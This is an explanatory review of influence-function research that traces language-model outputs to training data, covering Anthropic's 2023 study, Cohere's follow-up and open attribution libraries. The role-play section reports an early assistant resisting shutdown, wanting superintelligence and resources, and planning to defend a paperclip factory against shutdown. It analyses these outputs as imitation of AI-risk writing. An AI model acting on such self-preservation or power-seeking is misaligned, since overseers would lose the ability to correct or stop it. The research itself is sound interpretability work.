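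The scores were also small. On the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries had a text that scored above 1. A whole answer contains far more information than that, so the model must have learned to produce it from many texts together. *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), Anthropic's plain-language summary, describes the result as something between a handful of texts and millions.

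### Copying and famous quotations

Grosse and colleagues looked for direct copying in the keyword-filtered results, because a copied passage would share many words with the query. They examined many of the assistant's answers and found no clear case in which it had copied a whole sentence or followed a whole paragraph's flow of ideas.

A method that couldn't detect copying would give the same result, so the researchers tested theirs on six queries that contain famous passages, such as the Gettysburg Address and the first line of *Anna Karenina*. They scanned the unfiltered texts, and at every model size the top 100 texts for these queries all contained nearly identical passages.

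The check shows that the method finds passages that appear throughout the corpus. It is weaker evidence that the method would find a passage that appears only once or twice, because a scan of 10 million texts would probably not include it. For rare passages the researchers relied on the keyword filter, and they acknowledge that the model may have memorized texts in subtler ways they couldn't detect.

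Among the quotations, the top text for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, but the top text for the *Anna Karenina* line scored only 0.009, even though it quoted the line word for word. As with any text that a model already predicts well, a low score doesn't mean that the model didn't memorize the line.

### The order of words

The researchers noticed that in the most influential training texts for "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the phrase about the first president always came before the name. Texts with the name first might just be rarer, so they wrote their own training texts and computed the influence each would have. They used invented facts so that the model would not have seen them before. One query had the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the completion "Zorald Pfaff".

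| Text added to the training data | Influence on the query |
|---|---|
| The same statement, or a rewording with the name at the end | High |
| The statement without the name | Near zero |
| The statement with its meaning changed | Lower |
| An unrelated statement | Near zero |
| "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" | Much lower |
| The reversed statement with everything after the name removed | About the same as the full reversed statement |

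The last two rows show that the reversed sentence keeps some influence, and that removing the part about Astrobia makes no difference. All the remaining influence comes from the name. The reversed sentence would make the model slightly more likely to write "Zorald Pfaff", but would not teach it who the first president of Astrobia was. A second invented fact, that "Gleem is composed of hydrogenium and oxium", gave the same result.

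Order also mattered in translation. For a query in which an English passage is followed by its Mandarin translation, most of the top 100 training texts by influence also had English before Mandarin. The researchers report that swapping the two languages in these texts cut their influence by at least a factor of ten. The example they print shows a smaller drop, from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so most of the remaining influence did not depend on the English.

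Grosse and colleagues suggest that word order matters because a model's lower layers process the words of a phrase it reads, while its upper layers work out the exact words of a phrase it predicts. A text that begins with "George Washington" trains the lower layers to represent the name and the upper layers to predict what follows it. A query that begins with "the first President" needs lower layers that recognize that phrase and upper layers that produce the name. Because the layers don't share weights, what one set learns doesn't carry over to the other.

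Grosse and colleagues note that a full training run might still teach a model to connect the two orders in ways the influence formula doesn't capture. They did not retrain any model to check, though others have since done so.

### From English to Korean and Turkish

To see whether learning transfers between languages, the researchers translated the English shutdown query into Korean and Turkish. They then measured how much the ten most influential texts for the English query, all in English, influenced the translated versions. They repeated this for the query about water and for all four model sizes.

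On the smallest model, the English texts had almost no influence on the Korean and Turkish queries. The influence grew with model size, and Grosse said in his talk that at 52 billion parameters it was as strong as the influence on the English query.

This is some of the clearest evidence that larger models respond to meaning, since Korean and English sentences share almost no tokens. But it partly overlaps with the first finding. The researchers chose the ten texts separately for each model, and the smallest model's texts had mostly matched the English query by wording, a match that translation removes. The experiment also covers only two queries and tests transfer out of English but not into it.

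### Which layers contribute

Grosse and colleagues measured how much each layer of the 52-billion-parameter model contributed to influence, averaging over 50 queries and the 500 most influential texts for each. On average, influence was spread almost evenly from the lowest layers to the highest.

For individual queries, the influence was concentrated in particular layers. These were the upper layers for memorized quotations and simple facts, and the middle layers for maths, code and translation. For role-play, the influence also came mainly from the middle layers, with some from the lower and upper layers. The 810-million-parameter model had a similar but less consistent pattern, with no clear pattern for maths and code.

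The researchers then ranked texts using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. To save computation, they did this only for the 10,000 texts that had scored highest in the original scan. In one query, the assistant is asked about its goals and answers that it wants to become superintelligent and gather resources "in order to survive and thrive". The top text for the upper layers was about companies that learn quickly enough "to survive and thrive". The top text for the middle layers was an essay arguing that any machine with a goal will want to preserve itself. For the inflation query, the top text for the middle layers discussed consumer confidence and the trade deficit without mentioning the Consumer Price Index.

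Much earlier work saved time by computing influence only through a model's last layer. If these results are right, that shortcut tends to find texts that share words with the query and miss those that share its ideas.

### Role-play as imitation

The early assistant sometimes spoke like a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want. Three of the queries are examples: the shutdown conversation, the answer about becoming superintelligent, and a plan for making paperclips. In the paperclip query, a user asks for a good way to produce many paperclips and tells the assistant to think like a superintelligent agent with a goal. The assistant's plan includes defending the factory against attempts to shut it down.

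The paperclip plan closely follows a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips pursues that goal at any cost. On the 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts for this query and for the one about superintelligence were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from powerful AI. Many of those for the paperclip query discussed the thought experiment itself. On the 810-million-parameter model, the example text for the paperclip query was the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. Grosse said in his talk that the assistant didn't give this kind of answer when asked the same question about staplers.

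Grosse and colleagues conclude from these results that the assistant was imitating stories and descriptions of AI in its training texts. They consider the imitation fairly abstract because they found no nearly identical sentences in those texts. They also found no influential texts about complex plans, which they would have expected if the answers had come from real planning.

The researchers call this "weak evidence" against planning. A model might have learned to plan from so many texts that none would rank near the top. They prefer imitation mainly because it is the simpler explanation. The stapler example supports imitation, because a model that reasoned its way to defending the factory should do so for any product. But the example is a single remark in a talk, with no data on how often each answer occurred.

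### Limits of the study

The researchers studied only pretraining, although fine-tuning shapes much of how an assistant behaves. They say fine-tuning is harder to analyse because many different parameter settings fit the fine-tuning data equally well. Which one the model ends up with depends on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and on everything the model learned in pretraining. Current influence methods don't account for either factor. Grosse said in his talk that he considers fine-tuning the more important stage to understand. If a model ever began to scheme against people, he expects the cause would probably be an unintended effect of fine-tuning.

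Leaving out the attention layers may matter most for the findings on word order and translation, which depend on how the model connects words in a text.

Searching only part of the corpus affects the negative findings most. A text that ranks near the top of 10 million is influential whatever the rest of the corpus contains. But a search of the whole corpus could overturn the findings that no text about complex planning ranked highly and that no answer was copied. Grosse named such a search as a goal. It would show, for example, whether a model that solves a programming problem had seen a similar solution in training.

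The lists may look somewhat more thematic than the raw rankings because a filter removed texts whose influence came from only a few tokens, such as those that match the query in a single phrase. But the filter applied at every model size, and the small model's lists were still full of matching phrases.

### Whether anyone has scanned a larger model

Grosse and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their models were already far smaller than the best ones of the time. No leading lab appears to have published an influence scan of pretraining data for a larger model since. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists only two entries on influence functions up to July 2026, the 2023 study and its summary. Anthropic also publishes elsewhere and may use such methods internally, so this does not prove that the company stopped.

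Some of Anthropic's later work approaches similar questions by changing the training data and measuring the result. Most of the experiments in its research on misaligned behaviour in Claude, published in May 2026, consisted of further fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. This directly tests how a set of training examples affects a model, but it doesn't identify which pretraining texts the behaviour came from.

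Outside Anthropic, the largest comparable study is from the AI company Cohere, where Ruis (2024) ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. Google's 2024 paper, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, covers a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, but a corpus of over 160 billion tokens, about 30 times as many as Anthropic scanned. Riedl (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, used the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 and a sample of its public corpus. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues still cited the Anthropic and Cohere studies as the evidence that influence becomes more abstract in larger models.

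## The tools and corpora open to researchers outside the labs

To test Anthropic's findings on another model, a researcher needs software that computes influence scores and a model whose training data is public. Several free libraries now compute these scores, but only a few families of models, such as Pythia and OLMo, have public training data.

### Kronfluence

Kronfluence is a free Python library that computes influence with EK-FAC. Its main contributors are Juhan Bae (a lead author of Anthropic's study), Omkar Dige and Adil Asif.

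The user supplies a trained model, training texts, queries and a short task definition, which specifies how to compute the loss. The library then works in two stages:

1. It runs training texts through the model and fits the EK-FAC matrices.
2. It computes a score for every pair of query and training text, and returns a table with one row per query and one column per text.

Kronfluence works on any linear layer, which means that researchers can include the attention weights that Grosse and colleagues left out.

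The largest model Kronfluence can handle depends on the hardware and settings. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a newer rival library, reports running Kronfluence's EK-FAC on a model with 14 billion parameters, using one machine with eight GPUs. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper about another rival, reports running it on 3 billion parameters with four newer GPUs, but running out of memory at 7 billion.

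### Compressing the gradients

A stored gradient could be reused for every later query, but it contains one number for every weight under study, so several libraries shrink gradients by random projection. One of the best-known methods is LoGra, by Choe and colleagues, which comes with a library called LogIX.

For one layer, a text's gradient is a sum over its tokens of δaᵀ, where a is the layer's input at that token and δ is the gradient with respect to its output. LoGra multiplies both vectors by fixed random matrices before combining them:

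compressed gradient = Σ (P₁δ)(P₂a)ᵀ

If P₁ and P₂ have 64 rows each, the result has 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. The full gradient of a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million, and the software never has to build it. The curvature matrices also shrink to 64 by 64, which saves memory. When Liu and colleagues ran EK-FAC on a 3-billion-parameter model, one text at a time, it used 13 gigabytes of GPU memory with compression and 74 gigabytes in Kronfluence.

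The method works because random projection preserves dot products on average, but individual estimates are less precise. Two unrelated gradients have a cosine similarity near zero, but after an ordinary random projection to k numbers the estimate is typically off by about 1/√k, or 0.016 for 4,096 numbers. Adding up many layers cancels part of the error. Searching millions of texts offsets some of that gain, because the texts with the most overestimated scores rise to the top along with the influential ones. This is a particular concern for outputs whose influence is spread over many texts, since each true score is then small.

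Compressed gradients are also still much bigger than the texts. The 7-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues tested has 196 suitable layers, so each text's compressed gradient contains about 800,000 numbers, or 1.6 megabytes at two bytes per number. Storing the gradients for 10 million texts would take 16 terabytes, which a university could manage. Storing them for all of Dolma 3, cut into 512-token texts, would take about 18,000 terabytes.

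### Bergson and dattri-LLM

Bergson comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. It can save the gradients of a set of training texts to disk, so that each new query requires only computing its own gradient and searching the saved ones. For larger corpora, it can instead score the texts against a fixed list of queries as it reads them, and save only the scores.

Besides EK-FAC, Bergson includes the first open implementations of three methods:

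- **TrackStar**, Google's method, compares compressed, rescaled and length-normalized gradients from the finished model.
- **SOURCE** uses a few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. It divides training into segments and treats the curvature and the gradients as constant within each.
- **MAGIC** trains the model itself, saves enough of the process to retrace it, and differentiates the query's loss through every training step.

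MAGIC is the most exact of the three, but it doesn't work on a model that somebody else has trained. Its use on large models is therefore limited to fine-tuning. Quirke and colleagues used it on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, mostly about biosecurity. When they removed the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and trained again, the loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

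SOURCE needs only the checkpoints saved during training, so in principle researchers could apply it to the pretraining of models whose developers publish those checkpoints, as Ai2 does for Olmo. They could not apply it to the pretraining of Llama or Qwen, because only the final models are available.

The dattri-LLM library, from the University of Illinois and Google, is designed for speed. It can also collect gradients from an existing training run without changes to the training code. Liu and colleagues measured how many 512-token texts each library could process per second with EK-FAC, using four GPUs:

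| Library | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM (compressed) | 337 | 116 | 84 | 39 |
| LogIX (compressed) | 50 | 26 | 24 | 12 |
| Kronfluence | 8.3 | 1.0 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| Bergson | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Out of memory |

Much of this large gap comes from compression, since Kronfluence and Bergson fitted full-size curvature matrices in this test. The timing also includes that one-time fitting, so both would do better over a long scan. When Liu and colleagues ran all three without compression on a model with 410 million parameters, dattri-LLM took 223 seconds, Bergson 278 and Kronfluence 347.

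### How well the scores predict retraining

Liu and colleagues also tested the accuracy of the attribution scores. They trained three models a little further on 512 short passages from Wikipedia, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. For each of 64 other passages, they measured how the loss changed and compared this with the scores. The table shows the average rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match.

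| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | Olmo 3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.83 | Too large | Too large |
| SOURCE | 0.77 | 0.28 | Too large |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| TrackStar | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

"Too large" means that the method needed more memory or disk space than the test allowed. Compression made little difference for the two smaller models, but on Olmo 3 it reduced EK-FAC's correlation by a quarter while cutting the time needed from 3,444 seconds to 126.

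These numbers depend heavily on the test. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared the scores with 400 retrained models, using a standard measure of how well the summed scores of a set of texts predict the result of training on that set alone. MAGIC scored 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. The methods ranked in the same order as in Liu and colleagues' test of GPT-2, but EK-FAC's correlation was less than half as high. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues trained for only 16 steps and removed one passage at a time, which left less room for the effects of different texts to interact.

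Neither test covers pretraining, which lasts far longer, so the 0.40 figure does not measure how accurate EK-FAC is on the texts that Olmo 3 originally learned from.

Another way to test an attribution method is to teach a model something that only certain documents could have taught it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function. They then checked how many of the N documents that taught a fact were among a method's N highest-ranked documents.

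EK-FAC found the right document 70% of the time when each fact had one document, and 45% of the right documents when each fact had 50. TRAK, another gradient method, fell from about 90% to less than 10%. The keyword score BM25 did well in both cases because the invented names appeared in both the queries and the documents.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the usual loss is 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), which makes it 100 times smaller at p = 0.99. The tokens that state a fact the model has learned well contribute almost nothing, so the rest of the document outweighs them. Switching to the log-odds and averaging only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by between 35 percentage points (TrackStar) and 72 (the plain dot product).

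The log-odds also helped on an older benchmark of real facts, where Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents and retrained. At the largest number of removals, the drop in factual accuracy grew from 30% to 46% when EK-FAC used both the log-odds and an average over only the top tokens, though most methods gained little from the averaging.

This result suggests that Anthropic's study may have discarded evidence for factual queries when it left out texts whose influence came from a few tokens. It left them out because they often looked irrelevant. The two methods don't directly conflict, since Anthropic's filter caught only texts in which two or three tokens dominated, while Yu and colleagues kept ten tokens. Still, the factual queries would be worth rerunning without the filter.

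### How far the methods agree

The choice of method matters because different methods can pick out different texts. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) compared BM25 with EK-FAC on six small models, using 100 queries and 100,000 documents. For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the two methods' top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents on average, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. Without the curvature correction, the overlap was 1%, which fits Anthropic's finding that the correction brings up more texts with words from the query.

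The BM25 and EK-FAC rankings were almost the same for some queries and had nothing in common for others. For a query about opening locked doors, BM25's third result was a document about Scrum, a way of managing projects. EK-FAC ranked that document 9,772nd.

Anders and colleagues suggest using BM25 to pick candidates and influence to rank them. This saves computation, but by their own figures only 28% of EK-FAC's top 100 documents were in BM25's top 1,000, so a filter that kept those 1,000 would discard the other 72%.

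Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, are more sceptical of such shortcuts. They fine-tuned seven models of up to 8 billion parameters for five tasks and compared 12 methods on them. The methods fell into families based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning from a separate model) and shared words. Schoenegger and Roth tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a test on which guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family. Between families, it passed 65% only when the pair was shared words and embeddings.

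Even among gradient-based methods, the rankings with and without a curvature correction had almost no correlation on average, although one predicted the other's pairwise choices well. The pairwise test also counts a consistently reversed order as predictable, so the two methods probably agree on some queries and reverse each other on others. The correction in this study takes less compute than EK-FAC, and the results cover only fine-tuning. They are still a good reason not to treat a failure to reproduce Anthropic's findings with a different method as a refutation.

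### Corpora with models to match

The best corpus for testing abstraction is one used to train several models of different sizes. Otherwise a difference between a small model and a large one could come from their training data rather than their size.

| Corpus | Size | Models trained on it | Same data at several sizes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 800 gigabytes | Pythia, 14 million to 12 billion parameters | Yes, in the same order |
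| Dolma | 3 trillion tokens | OLMo, 1 and 7 billion | Yes |
| OLMo 2 data | About 4 trillion tokens | OLMo 2, 1 to 32 billion | Roughly, as the mix changed between releases |
| Dolma 3 | 5.9 trillion tokens | Olmo 3, 7 and 32 billion | Yes |
| C4 | Over 160 billion tokens in Google's search | T5, 60 million to 11 billion | Yes, but T5 learns to fill gaps in a text |
| Common Corpus | About 2 trillion tokens | Pleias, 350 million to 3 billion | Yes |

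EleutherAI's Pythia models allow the cleanest comparisons. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) says they vary "only in parameter count", and *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024) adds that they were all trained on the texts in the same order. EleutherAI released one set trained on the original Pile and another trained on a version without duplicates, so researchers can check whether repeated texts change the result.

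Pythia's weakness is that its largest model has only 12 billion parameters, which places it between Anthropic's second and third models in size. Olmo 3 includes a larger model but comes in only two sizes, which can show a difference but not a trend. The first Apertus models, from Switzerland, had 8 and 70 billion parameters, so the larger one exceeds Anthropic's largest model.

C4 is a cleaned collection of English web pages, and *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* is the main attribution study to use it. Common Corpus contains only public-domain or openly licensed text, so researchers can share the influential texts they find without copyright problems.

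### OLMoTrace finds matches, not influence

Ai2's OLMoTrace takes a response from an OLMo model and finds passages in the model's training data that match parts of it word for word. It searches the whole corpus of trillions of tokens in real time.

This is possible because of an index called infini-gram, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, and the software can find them by repeatedly halving the search range, much like looking up a word in a dictionary. OLMoTrace then uses BM25 to rank the documents it has found by relevance to the conversation.

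OLMoTrace does not use the model's parameters, so if two models gave the same response, it would find the same documents for both, even if one of them had never trained on that corpus. A match shows that the words were in the data, but not that the model would have answered differently without them. Common phrases match thousands of documents that made no difference to the response. A translation or a story with the same theme could also have a lot of influence without sharing any phrase with the response.

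BM25 also ignores word order, which can affect a text's influence. It would give the same score to "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" and to the reversed sentence, though Grosse and colleagues found that the latter had much lower influence.

Word-for-word search is better than influence, however, for checking whether a model copied its training data. A full search of an OLMo model's training data would find a passage even if it appeared only once, whereas Anthropic's partial scan could have missed it.

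### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have run Kronfluence, or any other EK-FAC tool, over Dolma at several model sizes. Such a study would be the closest an outsider could come to repeating Anthropic's central experiment on public data.

Two studies come close. Anders and colleagues ran EK-FAC on OLMo 2, but only at 1 billion parameters and on 100,000 documents from the DCLM web corpus, and they measured agreement between methods rather than abstraction. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) ran EK-FAC across the Pythia sizes with texts from the Pile, but it used only 400 sequences and 18 queries, to compare how much computing the methods required.

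Computing power is probably no longer the main obstacle. Anders and colleagues needed about an hour on 16 older GPUs for each query. At the speeds Liu and colleagues report, four current GPUs could scan 10 million texts in about 33 hours for a 7-billion-parameter model and about three days for a 14-billion-parameter model. That would match the size of Anthropic's scans, though compression would reduce accuracy. Researchers would still have to read the top texts for every query and model size and decide how abstract they are.

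## The same method at Cohere, on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters

The closest repeat of Anthropic's study comes from another AI company, Cohere. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to find which pretraining documents influenced two Cohere models when the models answered factual questions and worked through simple maths problems. They concluded that the models learn to solve such problems from many documents that demonstrate the procedure, rather than by memorizing answers. Ruis writes in a blog post that the project began with the opposite expectation. Ruis and colleagues presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2025.

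### Who had access to what

The researchers had access to the models' weights and pretraining data because several of them, including Ruis, did the work at Cohere. They were not fully independent of Anthropic's team, since Juhan Bae co-wrote both studies.

Ruis and colleagues published all their queries, the models' answers, a selection of influential documents and the correlations between queries. They did not release the pretraining data or their code, which is part of Cohere's internal software. Cohere has released a 35-billion-parameter model, but it was trained further than the version in the study. An outsider can therefore check that a published document explains how to calculate a slope, but can't recompute its influence score.

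To check the private code, the researchers compared it with Kronfluence on GPT-2. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.993, and the top-50 lists shared about 47 documents on average.

### The scan and the queries

Ruis and colleagues scanned 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in total. That is half the minimum Anthropic scanned in most of its experiments. They took six random documents from each training batch so that the sample would cover all of pretraining. Both models were trained on the same data.

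Most of the approximations came from Anthropic's method, including the restriction to MLP weights and the compression of query gradients. The researchers split the curvature matrices into two diagonal blocks for the 7-billion-parameter model and four for the larger one. In a test on GPT-2, scores computed with these shortcuts correlated with full EK-FAC scores at 0.95 and 0.93 respectively, so the larger model got a slightly cruder version of the method.

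The study differed from Anthropic's in two ways. It took the query gradients from fine-tuned versions of the models, but the document gradients and the curvature from the pretrained versions. The researchers also divided each score by the completion's information content in nats, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the completion. This makes long and short answers easier to compare. A raw score of 0.1 for a 20-nat completion becomes 0.005 per nat.

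Each model received 100 queries:

| Type | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40 questions, half answered correctly | 40 questions, half answered correctly |
| Reasoning | 20 two-step sums, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and 20 slopes of a line through two points | The same 20 slopes, and 20 linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91 |
| Control | 10 that resemble the factual questions and 10 that resemble the reasoning questions | The same mix, with different questions |

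The researchers chose maths tasks that the models got right at least 80% of the time. The control queries look similar but include the answer. For example, one gives the slope of a line as −22 and then asks for the slope.

### Retraining to justify EK-FAC

Ruis and colleagues tested whether influential documents affect accuracy as well as the probability of a completion. They fine-tuned models on small datasets, removed the examples with the highest influence and fine-tuned again, five times for each setting. They compared this with removing examples at random and with removing those that a plain dot product of gradients ranked highest.

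| Test | Examples removed | Random | Dot product | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, perplexity (higher is worse) | 300 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| 7-billion-parameter model on reading comprehension, accuracy | 2,000 of 8,000 | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions, accuracy | 2,500 of 10,000 | 81% | 79% | 74% |

EK-FAC found examples that mattered, although its advantage over the dot product in accuracy was small and the results varied a lot between runs. These experiments cover only fine-tuning. The researchers thought a similar test on part of the pretraining data would take too much compute, so nobody has removed the documents that rank highly in the main study to see whether the models get worse at maths.

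### What the correlations between queries show

The main evidence for procedural knowledge is that documents had similar influence on different problems of the same type. For every pair of queries, Ruis and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two queries' influence scores across all 5 million documents. For the smaller model, the average correlation was 0.32 between two slope problems, compared with 0.06 between two factual questions.

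With this many documents, even a correlation of 0.003 is statistically significant, so only the size of a correlation is informative. For each task, the researchers therefore found the highest correlation between one of its queries and any query outside the task. They then counted how many pairs of queries within the task had a higher correlation.

| Model and task | Pairs above the threshold | Highest correlation |
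|---|---|---|
| 35 billion, slopes | 138 of 190 | 0.96 |
| 7 billion, slopes | 120 of 190 | 0.88 |
| 7 billion, two-step sums | 84 of 190 | 0.96 |
| 35 billion, linear equations | 34 of 190 | 0.95 |
| 7 billion, factual | 5 of 780 | 0.63 |
| 35 billion, factual | 0 of 780 | – |

Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial similarities can explain most of the correlation for linear equations, but not for the other three maths tasks.

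Formatting also matters for those three tasks. For the larger model, two slope solutions that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. For the smaller model, the correlation was 0.55 between two solutions that used the same formula and reached the same answer but had different line breaks. The control queries don't show how much of the correlation is due to formatting, because a question that contains its own answer rarely leads to a worked solution in the same layout. A better control would use the same layout for a different procedure.

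The influence formula gives another reason for caution. If q₁ and q₂ are the gradients of two queries, the covariance of their scores over many documents is

q₁ · G⁻¹CG⁻¹q₂

where C is the covariance matrix of the documents' gradients. G is itself an average of products of gradients, so C is roughly proportional to G, and the whole expression is roughly proportional to q₁ · G⁻¹q₂. This is the influence that one query would have on the other if it were a training text. Two nearly identical solutions will therefore have highly correlated scores whatever the documents contain. A high correlation shows that the two solutions have similar gradients, but not whether the cause is the procedure, the layout or the wording. *Concept Influence* (2026) makes a related criticism, that standard influence scores depend too much on the syntax of the prompt.

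### What the influential documents contain

Reading the documents provides more direct evidence. For the slope problems, Ruis and colleagues found documents that show how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation, among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 queries on the smaller model and for all 20 on the larger one. These included a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line from two points and a multiple-choice question about the formula.

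In the smaller model's lists, 18 different documents of this kind appeared 38 times in total. In the larger model's lists, 8 documents appeared 51 times, so each ranked highly for about six problems on average, compared with two for the smaller model. We would expect this if the larger model had learned a more general procedure, but more uniform answers would have the same effect.

Sindlinger and colleagues object that Ruis and colleagues did not verify that high-scoring documents have the property that matters. A document may score highly because of another feature that often appears with that property. For example, a page with a slope formula usually also has equations, numbered steps and words like "points" and "line".

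Removing whole types of training data is one way to test this. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained a model with 152 million parameters on web text and four kinds of synthetic arithmetic, then tested it on problems that combine addition and multiplication in an order it had not seen. Starting from a point where the model had just begun to learn the skill, they continued training without one kind of data at a time:

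| Data removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single sums, such as 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Procedures described in words | 144 |
| Code that performs the steps | 139 |

The result for worked examples supports the idea that models learn procedures from demonstrations. But the worked examples were the only data in the same format as the test, and giving the same steps in words or code made little difference. Lee and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate the effect of the procedure from that of the format.

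### What a missing answer can't show

If a model solved problems by recalling answers, documents with those answers should rank highly. Ruis and colleagues used keywords and a larger Cohere model to search the top 500 documents for each query, the top 0.01% of the sample, and checked the matches by hand. For maths problems, they looked for the result of every step and counted an answer as found even if the steps were in separate documents.

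| Correctly answered questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7% | 0% |

The factual percentages correspond to about 11 and 6 questions, since each model had 20 correct factual answers. They don't show that the larger model depends less on stated facts, because only 16 of the 40 factual questions were the same for both models, and the larger one was asked more obscure ones, such as the year in which the Beinecke Library opened.

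Ruis and colleagues treat 30 to 55% as a high rate because it is far above the rate for reasoning. Sindlinger and colleagues cite the same figures as evidence that influence functions have trouble finding the documents that support a fact. Both readings are reasonable. The gap between facts and reasoning is large, but the method misses about half of the expected documents on its easier task, so its failure to find a document is weak evidence that the document is absent.

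As with Anthropic's search for copied text, the sample may not contain the answers. Suppose the full corpus had a trillion tokens, and the sample covered 0.25% of it. A document that appeared once would have a 1 in 400 chance of being in the sample, while one with a thousand copies would very likely be there. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might rely on documents too rare to show up.

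The researchers searched part of the wider sample to check whether it contained any answers. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, they found the result of at least one step in documents outside the top 500. This is good evidence against recall, because the sums use numbers between 0 and 20 and their results must be common in the training data. For slopes and linear equations, they found the results of only three steps outside the top 500. Because the sample held so few answers, the complete absence of answers from the larger model's lists is not very informative.

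The results also depend on the cutoff. One document containing 5 + 4 = 9 ranked 2,140th for the problem (5 + 4) × 2. The researchers count this as a miss, but it is in the top 0.05% of 5 million. The document was a long list of small sums, so it may have ranked there for its arithmetic in general. A worksheet containing 5 − 3 = 2 ranked second for a problem that needed that step, but it was also in the top 10 for 11 of the 20 sums. By contrast, the page that answered a question about housefly larvae was in the top 10 for no other query.

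### Influence per nat and the shape of the tail

For both models, documents usually had less influence per nat on reasoning than on factual answers, and that influence varied less between queries. Ruis and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning draws on a broader set of documents.

The length of the answers may explain part of the difference. Suppose a document raises the log-probability of one sentence by 0.1. If that sentence is a complete factual answer containing 2 nats, the score is 0.05 per nat. If it is one of ten steps in a solution containing 20 nats, the score is 0.005. Influence per nat would therefore also be low if the model recalled each step from a different document. The control queries, many with one-sentence answers, also had higher and more variable influence than the reasoning queries.

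Like Grosse and colleagues, the Cohere team found that the highest scores follow a power law. They fitted a line to the logarithms of rank and score for each query's top 500 documents, which gives

score ∝ rank^(−s)

For the larger model's correct answers, s averaged 0.36 for reasoning and 0.32 for facts, so the 500th document had about 11% of the top document's score for reasoning and 14% for facts. The formula α = 1 + 1/s converts these values to the exponent that Grosse and colleagues reported, giving about 3.8 and 4.1. Anthropic's shutdown query had an exponent of 2.28, which would give the 500th text less than 1% of the top score. By this measure, influence was spread more evenly in the Cohere models than for Anthropic's query, though the two teams studied different queries and may have fitted their curves differently.

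The steeper line for reasoning fits poorly with the procedural account, because it means the top documents hold a larger share of the influence for reasoning than for facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model needs to see a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence over many documents. They also say the difference may be noise. For the reasoning query with the steepest line, the top document was an unrelated one about a lunar eclipse in Kiribati. Unrelated documents appeared more often for the larger model.

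### Code and mathematics

Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were more common in the top 50 documents for reasoning than in the training data, by a factor of 50 for the smaller model and 62 for the larger one. For a source of maths and trivia, the factors were 24 and 21. Further down the rankings for reasoning, other code was about twice as common as in the training data, while for factual questions it was half as common.

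Two details weaken the conclusion that code teaches reasoning. Code and StackExchange were also overrepresented for the reasoning control queries, which require no reasoning, and they were about as common at the bottom of the rankings, among the documents that make the correct answers less probable. Code clearly affects these outputs a lot, but the rankings don't show whether it helps overall.

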